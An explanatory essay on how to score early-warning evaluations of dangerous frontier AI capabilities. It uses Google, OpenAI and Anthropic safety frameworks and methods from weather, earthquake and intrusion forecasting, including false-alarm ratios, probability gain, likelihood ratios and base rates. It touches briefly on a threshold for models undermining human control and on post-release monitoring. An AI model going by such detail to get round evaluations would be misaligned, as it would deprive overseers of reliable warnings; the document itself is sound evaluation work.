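# Scoring early warnings of dangerous AI capabilities: false alarms, probability gain and rare events

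## Early warnings of dangerous AI capabilities and how their errors are counted

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. An early-warning evaluation is a test of this kind meant to show when a dangerous ability is close, while the developer still has time to prepare. The developer may raise an alarm when no such ability follows, or fail to raise one before the ability arrives. Weather forecasters have counted both kinds of error since the 1880s, and seismologists and physicians have added their own methods. These methods also apply to AI once it is clear what event the warning concerns.

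Developers usually define that event as the crossing of a capability threshold, meaning that within a stated period a model reaches a level of ability at which it could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares this approach with three alternatives. A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used in training. It is easy to measure, but better algorithms can make small models dangerous, and some large models have only benign abilities. A risk threshold caps the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI lacks the historical data needed to derive such a figure. An outcome threshold names intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. Capability thresholds have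 become the most common type because they are more closely tied to harm than computation is and are easier to measure than risk. The Forum grants that capability is still an indirect proxy for risk. This matters when deciding whether an alarm was false.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest test of a dangerous capability that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Such tests are expensive, and most of the evaluations in use when he wrote were far easier, such as questions about chemical and biological weapons. A model that fails the easy questions would almost certainly fail the limit eval too, so a poor score is good evidence that the capability is absent. A good score is much weaker evidence that the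 capability is present, because a model may answer every question and still be unable to coach an amateur through the work. A developer that raises an alarm whenever a model passes one of these easier tests should therefore expect a fair number of false alarms, and more of them as models improve.

### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its safety policy around such tests in May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described "early warning evaluations" that would alert the company as a model approached a dangerous level of capability, and promised to run them often enough that the alert would come before the model reached that level. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) contains a more detailed design.

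Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To set one, the company traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. It has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyber attacks, for harmful manipulation and for machine-learning research. A model reaches the cyber level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the level for automated research when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Because these definitions describe effects in the world, people have to judge which test scores would correspond to them.

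Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs, which mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), as updated in April 2026, gives the aim as spotting less extreme risks sooner. A TCL lies below a CCL but marks a danger in its own right, which calls for proportionate safeguards. An alert threshold, the evaluation result at which the developer raises an alarm, also lies below a CCL, but reaching it means only that a CCL may be near.

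Before the first external release of a new frontier model, testers run early-warning evaluations built around specific threat scenarios. They try to give the model suitable supporting software and extra computing time, because systems later built with the model can do more than the model alone. They then compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google sets "marginally earlier" than the CCL. The threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. It need not be a single number, since it can include expert assessments and other information. For later versions of the same model, Google first checks whether performance has risen materially. It considers a new full assessment only if the rise could undermine its earlier reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

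The distance between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer. How large it must be depends on the speed of progress and the time between assessments. Suppose that a score of 70 on a set of tests corresponds to the CCL, that scores rise by three points a month, and that assessments are four months apart. A new model could then score 12 points higher than the last one tested, so the alert threshold must be 58 or lower. If progress doubles to six points a month, a model that scores 57 would set off no alarm, but the developer could have a model that scores 81 by the next assessment. When the buffer is no longer adequate, Google allows for either running the evaluations more often or adjusting the alert threshold. In the example, testing every two months would make the 12-point buffer adequate again. Keeping the four-month interval would mean lowering the alert threshold to 46, and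 models well short of the CCL would then set off more alarms. How many of those alarms a developer should accept depends on how harmful false alarms and misses would be.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on protecting the model against theft and on safeguards against misuse. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold itself. This is sensible engineering, but it complicates later scoring, because pooling results from before and after the change averages the performance of two different rules.

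OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical capability level in each of three risk areas. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI has since committed to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains a table of capability thresholds, but Anthropic does not specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. It relies instead on reasoned arguments about safety and on a risk report published every three to six months.

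### What an alarm asserts

A developer that raises an alarm may be claiming that a model has the capability now, that a model will have it before the next assessment, or that harm will follow. The first two claims are capability warnings. The third is a prediction of harm, and different evidence would confirm or refute it.

An alarm about the present concerns a model that already exists. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model. Harder testing of the same model can, in principle, show whether such an alarm was right. Google's alert thresholds are used for warnings about the months until the next assessment. A scorer has to wait to check one of these warnings, and the answer may well come from a different model than the one that triggered it.

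"We cannot rule it out" is a weaker statement than "the model can do it". It describes the developer's evidence, and better evidence might show either that the model has the capability or that it doesn't. The statement still counts as an alarm if the developer acts on it, because the people who must respond face the same burden. Scoring is harder when the phrase is part of a threshold's definition. Google defines its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness as the point at which, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Whether a model has reached that level therefore depends partly on how good Google's evidence is. An alarm that it has done so is close to true by definition, and is weak evidence of anyone's skill at foreseeing capabilities.

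Whether harm follows is a poor test of whether one of these alarms was correct. A capability threshold describes what a model could contribute to without safeguards, and the purpose of the alarm is to get safeguards into place. If a developer raises an alarm, restricts the model and no attack follows, a correct warning may be the reason. An attack also requires an attacker, materials, opportunity and some luck. Karnofsky points out that even with limit evals, there is a gap between a model that passes tests in a controlled environment and one that materially raises risk in the world. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Scoring alarms against events of that size would mark nearly all of them false for as long as no such catastrophe happened, including every alarm that had described a model's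 abilities correctly.

### The four outcomes

With the event defined as a crossing, each assessment window has one of four outcomes: a hit (the developer raised an alarm and a crossing followed), a false alarm (an alarm but no crossing), a miss (a crossing but no alarm) or a correct silence (neither). The table below shows these outcomes for 1,000 imaginary windows. It assumes that the base rate *p*, the chance of a crossing in any one window, is 2%, and that the developer raises an alarm before 80% of crossings and in 10% of windows without a crossing.

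| | Crossing | No crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 hits | 98 false alarms | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 misses | 882 correct silences | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Most measures of a warning's quality are ratios between these cells, and they differ in what they divide by. The hit rate, *H*, which physicians call sensitivity, is the number of hits divided by the number of crossings, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of windows without a crossing, here 98 out of 980, or 10%. The false-alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of alarms, here 98 out of 114, or 86%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that a crossing did follow, here 16 out of 114, or 14%.

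The alarm fraction, τ, is the share of all windows that the developer spends under alarm, rightly or wrongly. It is given by τ = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which is 11.4% in the example. It is needed because a developer could get a hit rate of 100% by keeping its alarm on permanently, but its alarm fraction would then also be 100%.

Many writers say "false-alarm rate" when they mean the false-alarm ratio, the abbreviation FAR fits both, and some statistical texts call *F* the "false positive ratio". A reader who meets a bare "false-alarm rate" therefore has to find out whether the author divided the false alarms by the quiet windows or by all the alarms. For the same imaginary developer, the first calculation gives 10% and the second gives 86%.

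Plain accuracy, the share of all windows that the forecaster got right, does not make these distinctions, and when events are rare, a forecaster who never warns can score higher on it than one who does. In the spring of 1884, John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, issued experimental forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike particular districts of the country. His 2,803 forecasts included 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. He was right 2,708 times, an accuracy of 96.6%. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same year that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, but would have missed all 51 cases in which a tornado came.

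| Measure | Imaginary developer | Finley, 1884 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2.6% |
| False-alarm ratio | 86% | 72% |
| Alarm fraction | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy of permanent silence | 98.0% | 98.2% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because cases without a tornado far outnumber those with one. Correct forecasts of no tornado make up 96% of Finley's record, and he would have made about as many had he known nothing about tornadoes. His forecasts did contain information, since a tornado followed 28 of his 100 alarms, while fewer than 2% of all his cases involved a tornado. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this, and it would have been higher if he had never forecast a tornado.

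The false-alarm rate has a weaker form of the same problem, because its denominator also includes the quiet cases. Suppose the imaginary developer also tests 1,000 small models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and raises no alarm for any of them. Its false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 4.9%, with no gain in skill. The false-alarm ratio stays at 86%, since the extra tests produced no alarms. Anyone who reports a false-alarm rate for AI evaluations therefore needs to state which models were counted, and should leave out those that never had a realistic chance of crossing the threshold.

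Finley could check his forecasts more easily than AI developers can, because people generally notice a tornado. A crossing leaves no comparable trace, so someone has to decide that it happened, and the Frontier Model Forum lists how to make that determination among its open questions. A limit eval is a natural test, but an imperfect one. Karnofsky allows that a model could do well on it and still lack the dangerous capability. Silences are harder to check than alarms, because a developer following Google's procedure looks more closely at the model after an alarm but has less reason to after a silence. A missed crossing may therefore be counted as a correct silence until monitoring after release, or an incident, reveals it, which makes the hit rate look better than it is in the meantime.

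### Conventions to fix before counting

Two scorers who agree on the facts can still fill in the table differently. They need to settle several conventions before seeing the results, because each convention can turn a poor record into a good one.

The number of false alarms depends on the unit of counting, which could be a model, a release or a calendar quarter. Google treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities stem mainly from the same foundational training run, though it may test several of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to use by employees, and another before external release. If the same doubtful result sets off a false alarm at both reviews, counting by review gives two false alarms, while counting by model gives one. Counting by model seems fairer here, since the second alarm added no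 new information. Counting by quarter makes it easier to compare developers that release at different speeds.

The unit also has to specify the threshold, because a developer that checks four thresholds at each assessment has four chances to raise a false alarm. If each has a false-alarm rate of 10% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quiet window is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The staff who respond to alarms would face false alarms in 34% of quiet windows, even though the record for each threshold showed a rate of 10%.

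Scoring an alarm also requires a window, the period within which the crossing must occur for the alarm to count as a hit. Google's alert thresholds imply a window that runs until the next critical capability assessment. This is sensible for the company, but the window's length varies with the release schedule. Anthropic's risk reports would suggest a window of three to six months. A longer window makes it easier to be right. If the chance of a crossing is 2% in each quarter, it is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, over a year. A developer that warned of a crossing "within the year" would therefore score almost four times as many hits by luck as one that named the quarter.

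An alarm is also useful only if its lead time, the interval between the alarm and the model crossing the threshold, is at least as long as the developer needs to get its safeguards ready. This can take a while, since Karnofsky reserves the thresholds for risks whose mitigations could be hard to achieve, such as protecting a model's weights (the numerical values that make it work) against thieves who have help from insiders. If a developer needs three months for this and the alarm comes three weeks before the crossing, a scorer interested in preparedness would record a miss, even though the forecast was correct.

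An alarm that a model already has the capability gives no lead time before the model crosses the threshold. It can still leave time before release, which may be enough to deal with misuse by outside customers, but not with dangers that begin inside the company. If the alarm comes this late for one of its Critical levels, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It is best to record lead time before the threshold and lead time before release separately.

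Alarms that come too early are harder to score. Suppose a developer raises an alarm at the start of the third quarter and keeps it in force until a model crosses the threshold in the sixth. Counting by quarter gives two correct silences, three false alarms and a hit, for a false-alarm rate of 60%. Counting by alarm gives one hit, with at least nine months of notice and no errors. Both counts are defensible, and the usual compromise is to set a maximum lead time. The alarm then lapses after, say, two quarters unless the developer renews it, and each lapse without a crossing counts as a false alarm. It also helps to report the alarm fraction, here four quarters out of six, so that readers can see how much of the period was under alarm even if the scorer counted the alarm as a single success.

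It may be unclear when a model crossed a capability threshold. One of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical self-improvement, which it labels a lagging indicator, is met when models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Nobody could confirm such a crossing until months after it began. An alarm raised in the meantime counts as late if the scorer dates the crossing from the start of the acceleration, but early if the scorer uses the date of confirmation.

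The last convention follows from a difference between capabilities and the natural hazards for which most of these methods were designed. A fault can go quiet after an earthquake and rupture again, but a capability usually persists once frontier models have reached it, because developers still know how to produce it and later models tend to have it too. The thresholds are also defined against fixed baselines, so the spread of capable models cannot undo a crossing. Google measures a model's contribution to misuse against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021.

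If progress continues, it is safe to predict for many thresholds that a model will cross them one day, so an alarm without an end date can hardly turn out false. A crossing within a particular window is rare, and the 2% in the imaginary example refers to such a window. Once a developer has crossed a threshold, the scorer has to remove that threshold from the developer's count. Otherwise every later window with the alarm still on would count as another hit, and one event would keep raising the hit rate.

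Retiring thresholds in this way leaves few events to count. A developer can cross a given threshold for the first time only once, and the thresholds change. In May 2024, Dragan and colleagues listed autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research as the domains for Google's critical levels. Version 3.1 replaced biosecurity with a category that also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, added harmful manipulation, and no longer listed autonomy separately. A scorer can carry a threshold's record across such a revision only if the old and new definitions describe the same ability, and must otherwise restart the count from zero.

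## Probability gain, likelihood ratios and base rates

A person who receives an alarm wants to know how likely a crossing has become. Calculating this takes the base rate as well as the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because those two rates only measure how often alarms occur in windows with and without a crossing. In the imaginary developer's 1,000 windows, a crossing followed 16 of the 114 alarms, so an alarm raised the probability of a crossing from 2% to 14%, which is a large rise but still leaves a crossing unlikely.

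### Probability gain

Seismologists express such a rise as a probability gain, *G*, which is the probability of the event given an alarm, divided by the base rate:

*G* = P(crossing | alarm) / *p*

The vertical bar stands for "given". The imaginary developer's gain is 14.0% divided by 2%, or 7.0. A gain of 1 means an alarm does not change the probability of a crossing, and a gain below 1 means a crossing is less likely after an alarm than at other times.

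A scorer can also get the gain from the hit rate and the alarm fraction. A hit requires a crossing, which has probability *p*, and an alarm before it, which has probability *H*, so hits make up a share *pH* of all windows. Alarms, true or false, make up a share τ. The probability of a crossing given an alarm is therefore *pH*/τ, and dividing by *p* leaves

*G* = *H*/τ, where τ = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

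In this form, the gain compares the share of crossings the developer caught with the share of windows it spent under alarm. The imaginary developer caught 80% of crossings while under alarm 11.4% of the time. Had it raised the same number of alarms at random, it would have caught about 11.4% of crossings, for a gain of 1. *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*, a paper about a statistical model in which each earthquake can trigger others, uses the same ratio under the name "prediction gain". An overcautious developer that keeps its alarm on for half of all windows can't have a gain above 2, even if it catches every crossing. The Molchan diagram plots the share of crossings missed against the share of windows under alarm.

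Probability gain comes from attempts to predict large earthquakes from the unusual phenomena that sometimes precede them, such as ground uplift, swarms of small shocks and changes in radon levels. Aki (1981), in *A Probabilistic Synthesis of Precursory Phenomena*, proposed it as a concept that could unify different areas of earthquake prediction research. Imoto points out in *Earthquake probability based on empirical relations* that another seismologist, Utsu, had published an equivalent formula in 1977. Nakatani (2020), in *Evaluation of Phenomena Preceding Earthquakes and Earthquake Predictability*, still uses the gain as a common scale for signals as different as slow slip on faults and animal behaviour, with lead times from minutes to decades.

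Psychologists use "probability gain" differently, to mean the expected rise in the share of cases that a person classifies correctly once they know the answer to a question. *Finding useful questions* compares this measure, which it calls "probability gain (error minimization)", with other norms for judging how useful a question is. In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) argue that people who learn from experience choose the information that maximises probability gain.

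The two quantities can be very different. As with Finley's tornadoes, someone guessing whether each of the imaginary developer's windows contained a crossing would be right most often by always saying "no". An alarm raises the probability of a crossing to only 14%, so "no" would still be the best guess after an alarm. The evaluation never changes the best guess, so its probability gain is zero in the psychologists' sense, although it is 7 in the seismologists' sense. The psychologists' measure treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it is a poor guide when a miss could do far more harm. From here on, "probability gain" has the seismologists' meaning.

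### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how often a signal appears before a crossing divided by how often it appears when none follows. For an alarm it is *H*/*F*, and for a silence it is (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*). For the imaginary developer, these are 80%/10%, or 8, and 20%/90%, or about 0.22. A signal is evidence for a crossing if its ratio is above 1 and evidence against one if it is below 1. Neither formula contains *p*, so the ratios describe how well the evaluation separates windows with a crossing from those without, however common crossings are.

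Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 2% chance corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Windows with both an alarm and a crossing make up a share *pH* of the total, and windows with an alarm but no crossing make up a share (1 − *p*)*F*. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of a crossing after an alarm:

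odds after the alarm = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *H*/*F*

The odds after the alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the example, odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49, which is a probability of 8/57, or 14%. If no alarm sounds, the likelihood ratio is 0.22 and the odds fall to about 1 to 220, a probability of 0.45%.

The gain and the likelihood ratio of an alarm are closely related. Writing *LR* for *H*/*F* and dividing the top and bottom of *H*/τ by *F* gives

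*G* = *LR* / (1 + *p*(*LR* − 1))

With a likelihood ratio of 8 and a base rate of 2%, this is 8/1.14, or 7.0 again. When *p* is very small, the denominator is close to 1 and the gain is almost equal to the likelihood ratio. As *p* grows, the gain of an informative alarm falls further below the likelihood ratio. The gain cannot exceed 1/*p*, because no probability can exceed 100%. An evaluation that never raised a false alarm would have a gain of 50 at a base rate of 2%, but 10 at a base rate of 10%. Ranking two evaluations by their gains is therefore misleading unless the base rate was the same for both.

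A likelihood ratio of 8 is also an average over every result that sets off the alarm. Suppose the imaginary developer divides its alarms into strong ones, where the model's score was far above the alert threshold, and marginal ones, where the score barely reached it. Strong alarms occur before 60% of crossings and in 2% of quiet windows, and marginal alarms occur before 20% of crossings and in 8% of quiet windows. The totals are still 80% and 10%. But a strong alarm has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of a crossing to 38%, while a marginal one has a ratio of 2.5 and raises it to just under 5%. A developer that announces only that a model reached the alert threshold withholds how far above it the model scored, which would help others judge the alarm.

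Estimating a separate probability for each range of scores takes a lot of data. Gertsik, Kelbert and Krichevets (2013), in *Earthquake forecasting*, do this for earthquakes by dividing a region and a period into cells. For each range of a warning signal, they find the share of cells with values in that range that contained a strong earthquake. They note that usually only a few earthquakes fall into any one range. When several signals are combined, most combinations of values have no earthquakes at all. AI developers have far fewer crossings to count than seismologists have earthquakes.

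### Why most alarms about rare events are false

About six in seven of the imaginary developer's alarms are false, although its evaluation is right in 80% of windows with a crossing and 90% of windows without one. This is because there are 49 quiet windows for every crossing. Each quiet window has a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, so the 49 produce an average of 4.9 false alarms, while the single crossing produces an average of 0.8 correct alarms.

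Catching more crossings would do little to make the alarms more credible. Raising the hit rate from 80% to 100% at the same false-alarm rate would increase the share of alarms that are true from 14% to 17%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% instead would increase that share to 25%. For half of the alarms to be true, hits and false alarms must be equally common, so *pH* = (1 − *p*)*F*. With a base rate of 2% and a hit rate of 80%, *F* would have to fall to about 1.6%, roughly a sixth of its original value. The likelihood ratio would then be 49, which is what it takes to turn starting odds of 1 to 49 into even odds.

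The hit rate matters more when there is no alarm. The chance of a crossing is then 0.45%, but it is low mostly because the base rate is only 2%. Raising the hit rate to 95% would cut the chance to 0.11%. A developer should therefore lower its false-alarm rate if it wants people to believe its alarms, and raise its hit rate if it wants to release models safely after no alarm.

Suppose that five developers like this one each check four thresholds three times a year, for a total of 60 assessments. They should expect about six false alarms and one true alarm a year, and a miss about every four years. A single year could look much worse than these averages. If the assessments are independent, a year has a 38% chance of containing no true alarm and only a 0.2% chance of containing no false one. The chance that the first six alarms are all false is 40%. A run of six false alarms is therefore weak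 evidence that the evaluations are worse than their developers claimed, though it may seem stronger to the people who responded to all six.

More frequent testing can lower the share of alarms that are true. If the chance of a crossing is 2% a quarter, it is about 0.67% a month. If a developer switches from quarterly to monthly assessments, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate at each, the share of true alarms falls from 14% to 5%, because there are three times as many chances to raise a false alarm but no more crossings to detect. The real effect should be smaller, since a model that sets off a false alarm in March will probably do so again in April, and the developer may count the two as one. Still, Google's option of testing more often when its safety buffer becomes too small leads to more false alarms, as does lowering the alert threshold.

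An alarm with a 14% chance of being correct can still be worth acting on, depending on how burdensome the precautions are and how much harm they could prevent.

### High gains at low probabilities

The best-studied warnings of this kind concern earthquakes. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009, Italy's civil protection department appointed the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a group of geoscientists from nine countries, to examine what forecasters could do. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), illustrates probability gain with a small area where the chance of a large earthquake during some short period is 0.01%, based on long-term records. If several small earthquakes that could be foreshocks occur there, the chance might rise to 1%. That is a probability gain of 100, but there would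 still be a 99% chance that no large earthquake follows.

Real earthquake forecasts resemble the illustration. The Commission found that models of how earthquakes trigger one another reached gains of about 10 to 100 over short periods, and that models based on records of past foreshocks could reach 100 to 1,000. Even so, the probability of a damaging earthquake typically stayed below 1% a day. The Commission called these gains "nominal" because they were highly uncertain and few of the models had been tested against enough observations. Jordan, who had chaired the Commission, wrote in *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) that the probabilities rarely exceeded a few percent even over days or weeks, and that the value of such information to the public was "by no means clear".

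Methods that forecast further ahead have much lower gains. The Commission gives gains of 2 to 4 for methods based on patterns of seismic activity months or years before a large earthquake. For a section of the San Andreas fault that last ruptured around 1680, accounting for the time since then gives a gain of 1.7 over a 30-year period. Nine years later, Nakatani reviewed a wider range of signals and found gains above 100 only for foreshocks, where they sometimes exceed 10,000. Phenomena that ordinary aftershock triggering can't explain had gains below 20. Combining the two kinds of evidence can sometimes produce a forecast such as a 10% chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake within a week and a few hundred kilometres. Nakatani calls this level of forecast "fairly scaring", although an alarm based on it would be wrong nine times in ten.

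By these standards, the imaginary developer's gain of 7 is modest, but its alarms are more credible than most earthquake forecasts. A gain of 7 on a base rate of 2% gives a probability of 14%, whereas a gain of 1,000 on a base rate of 0.001% gives only 1%. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a high gain for alarms that were nearly all false. It is better to publish both the gain and the probability after an alarm.

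The gain also depends on which cases the scorer uses to calculate the base rate. The Commission describes later calculations of the gain a triggering model would have given on the day before the L'Aquila earthquake. The gain was between 5 and 25 over an area of about 3,600 square kilometres, and about 100 over the roughly 100 square kilometres where the foreshocks had occurred. Even in that smaller area, the chance of a large earthquake that day was still much less than 1%.

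Something similar happens if the imaginary developer again pads its record with 1,000 small models that neither set off an alarm nor cross a threshold. The base rate falls from 2% to 1% and the alarm fraction from 11.4% to 5.7%, so the gain doubles to 14. The probability of a crossing after an alarm is still 14%, because the extra models add no alarms or crossings.

The Commission also concludes that when the probability of an event is always low, a yes-or-no forecaster who raises alarms will mostly be wrong, while one who stays silent to avoid false alarms will miss the events. No choice of threshold removes both problems. The Commission therefore recommends publishing probabilities, which contain more information than alarms derived from them. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) still lists achieving a good hit rate without a high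 false-alarm rate among the main unsolved problems of earthquake forecasting.

The base-rate problem is even worse in computer security, where software searches network records for signs of an intruder. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considers a small installation with a few dozen users that generates a million log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002% of records.

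Axelsson shows that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. But if its false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be true even with perfect detection. Staff would get around 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones, and Axelsson expects that they would no longer care when an alarm went off. People commit what he calls the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the event is. In his medical example, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. A positive result multiplies the probability of disease by 98, to about 1%.

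AI developers face a milder version of this problem. They run perhaps dozens of assessments a year, whereas Axelsson's detector judges 100,000 groups of records a day, and the chance of a crossing in each assessment is presumably much higher than 0.002%. A careful evaluation might achieve a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, but it could not achieve one in 100,000. His argument applies more directly to automated systems that monitor models after release, since these may have to search millions of conversations or actions for a few dangerous ones.

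### Combining several signals

A developer can make alarms more credible by requiring more than one piece of evidence. If two signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the imaginary developer runs a second evaluation with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the first. If both raise an alarm, the combined likelihood ratio is 8 × 8, or 64. The odds of a crossing rise from 1:49 to 64:49, which is a probability of 57%. If the first raises an alarm and the second does not, the combined ratio is 8 × 0.22, or 1.8, and the probability is only 3.5%.

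Two evaluations are independent here if knowing the result of one does not help predict the result of the other, both among windows with a crossing and among windows without one. Their results will still tend to agree across all windows, because both evaluations respond to crossings.

Utsu and Aki had this use in mind when they worked on probability gain. Ogata (2013), in *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research*, explains that the probability of a large earthquake is so small to begin with that no single anomaly raises it far enough to be of much use in preventing disasters, but several at once might. He gives an exact formula for combining independent signals, which amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios, and a simpler approximation that multiplies the gains:

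P(event | all signals) ≈ *p* × *G*₁ × *G*₂ × …

The approximation works when all the probabilities are very small, as they usually are for a large earthquake on a given day. It fails for the imaginary developer. Multiplying a base rate of 2% by two gains of 7.0 gives 98%, but the correct answer is 57%. Adding a third alarm gives 691%, which is impossible, and the correct answer is 91%. Anyone who uses the method for AI evaluations should therefore multiply likelihood ratios instead of probability gains.

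Ogata describes an analysis of unusual electrical signals recorded in the ground at four stations near Beijing. In a statistical model of one station's data, the rate of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more varied between half and ten times its average. When he and a colleague combined all four stations, assuming they were roughly independent, the range widened to between a tenth and 100 times the average. Utsu similarly combined uplift, a swarm of small earthquakes and a group of other anomalies, and calculated a high probability for an earthquake that struck near Japan's Izu Peninsula in 1978, although none of these signs implied a very high probability on its own. Both calculations came after the earthquakes.

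The formula's weak point is its assumption that signals are independent, since four stations in one region may all pick up the same disturbance. Imoto reports that seismologists have hardly used the formula since, apart from a few cases such as characteristic earthquakes in California, because they have found few reliable precursors other than foreshocks and because the assumption is doubtful. *Assigning probability gain for precursors of four large Chinese earthquakes* extends Aki's method to signals that depend on one another and offers a criterion for choosing which to include. It gives probabilities of 7% to 9% a day immediately before the four earthquakes.

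Scores on AI benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning are strongly correlated. Two evaluations of the same dangerous capability are likely to have more in common than two general benchmarks, because they may use similar questions, the same software around the model and the same mistaken idea of what the task requires in practice. A model that does well on written questions but couldn't help anyone in a laboratory may set off false alarms on every written test the developer has.

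Suppose the imaginary developer's two evaluations are correlated. When the first raises a false alarm, the second raises one too in 50% of cases, rather than the 10% that independence would imply. When the first correctly raises an alarm before a crossing, the second does too in 90% of cases. Given the first alarm, the second therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 90%/50%, or 1.8. The two alarms together raise the probability of a crossing to 23%, but a developer that assumed independence would calculate 57%. If the second evaluation always gave the same result as the first, the probability would stay at 14%, however many such tests the developer ran.

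A second test is therefore worth more if it can fail for different reasons from the first. If written questions raise an alarm, a trial in which novices try to do a safe but similar task with the model's help should be more informative than another set of questions, even if it has the same error rates on its own. The limit evals that Karnofsky describes would suit this role. They are too expensive to run on every model, but the imaginary developer would need them after only 11.4% of its assessments.

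The way a developer combines its tests also affects its hit rate and false-alarm rate. If it raises an alarm only when two independent evaluations are both positive, its false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%, but its hit rate falls from 80% to 64%. If it raises an alarm when either is positive, it catches 96% of crossings, but its false-alarm rate rises to 19% and only 9% of its alarms are true. A developer that keeps adding tests and responds to any positive result will miss very few crossings but will raise alarms much of the time.

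*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same base-rate problem as Axelsson and observes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting for more evidence is less attractive when the warning concerns an AI model that is about to be released, unless the developer postpones the release. The developer can still take easy precautions after the first signal and hold off on more burdensome ones until a different kind of test confirms it.

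### When the base rate is unknown or rising

Nobody knows the true base rate for crossings of AI capability thresholds, because there have been too few to estimate it with any confidence. The 2% in the example is an assumption. The table shows the results for different base rates, with the hit rate held at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
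| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Probability gain | 7.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Highest possible gain | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| Probability of a crossing after an alarm | 3.9% | 14% | 47% |
| Probability of a crossing after a silence | 0.11% | 0.45% | 2.4% |
| False-alarm rate at which half of alarms are true | 0.4% | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| False alarms in 60 assessments | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| True alarms in 60 assessments | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

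Two people who agree about the quality of an evaluation can therefore disagree about what its alarms mean. Someone who thinks crossings are rare will expect 96% of alarms to be false, while someone who thinks they are fairly common will expect about half to be false. Measuring the hit rate and false-alarm rate more accurately would not settle their disagreement. Developers can help by publishing those two rates, or at least the likelihood ratio, so that readers can apply their own base rate.

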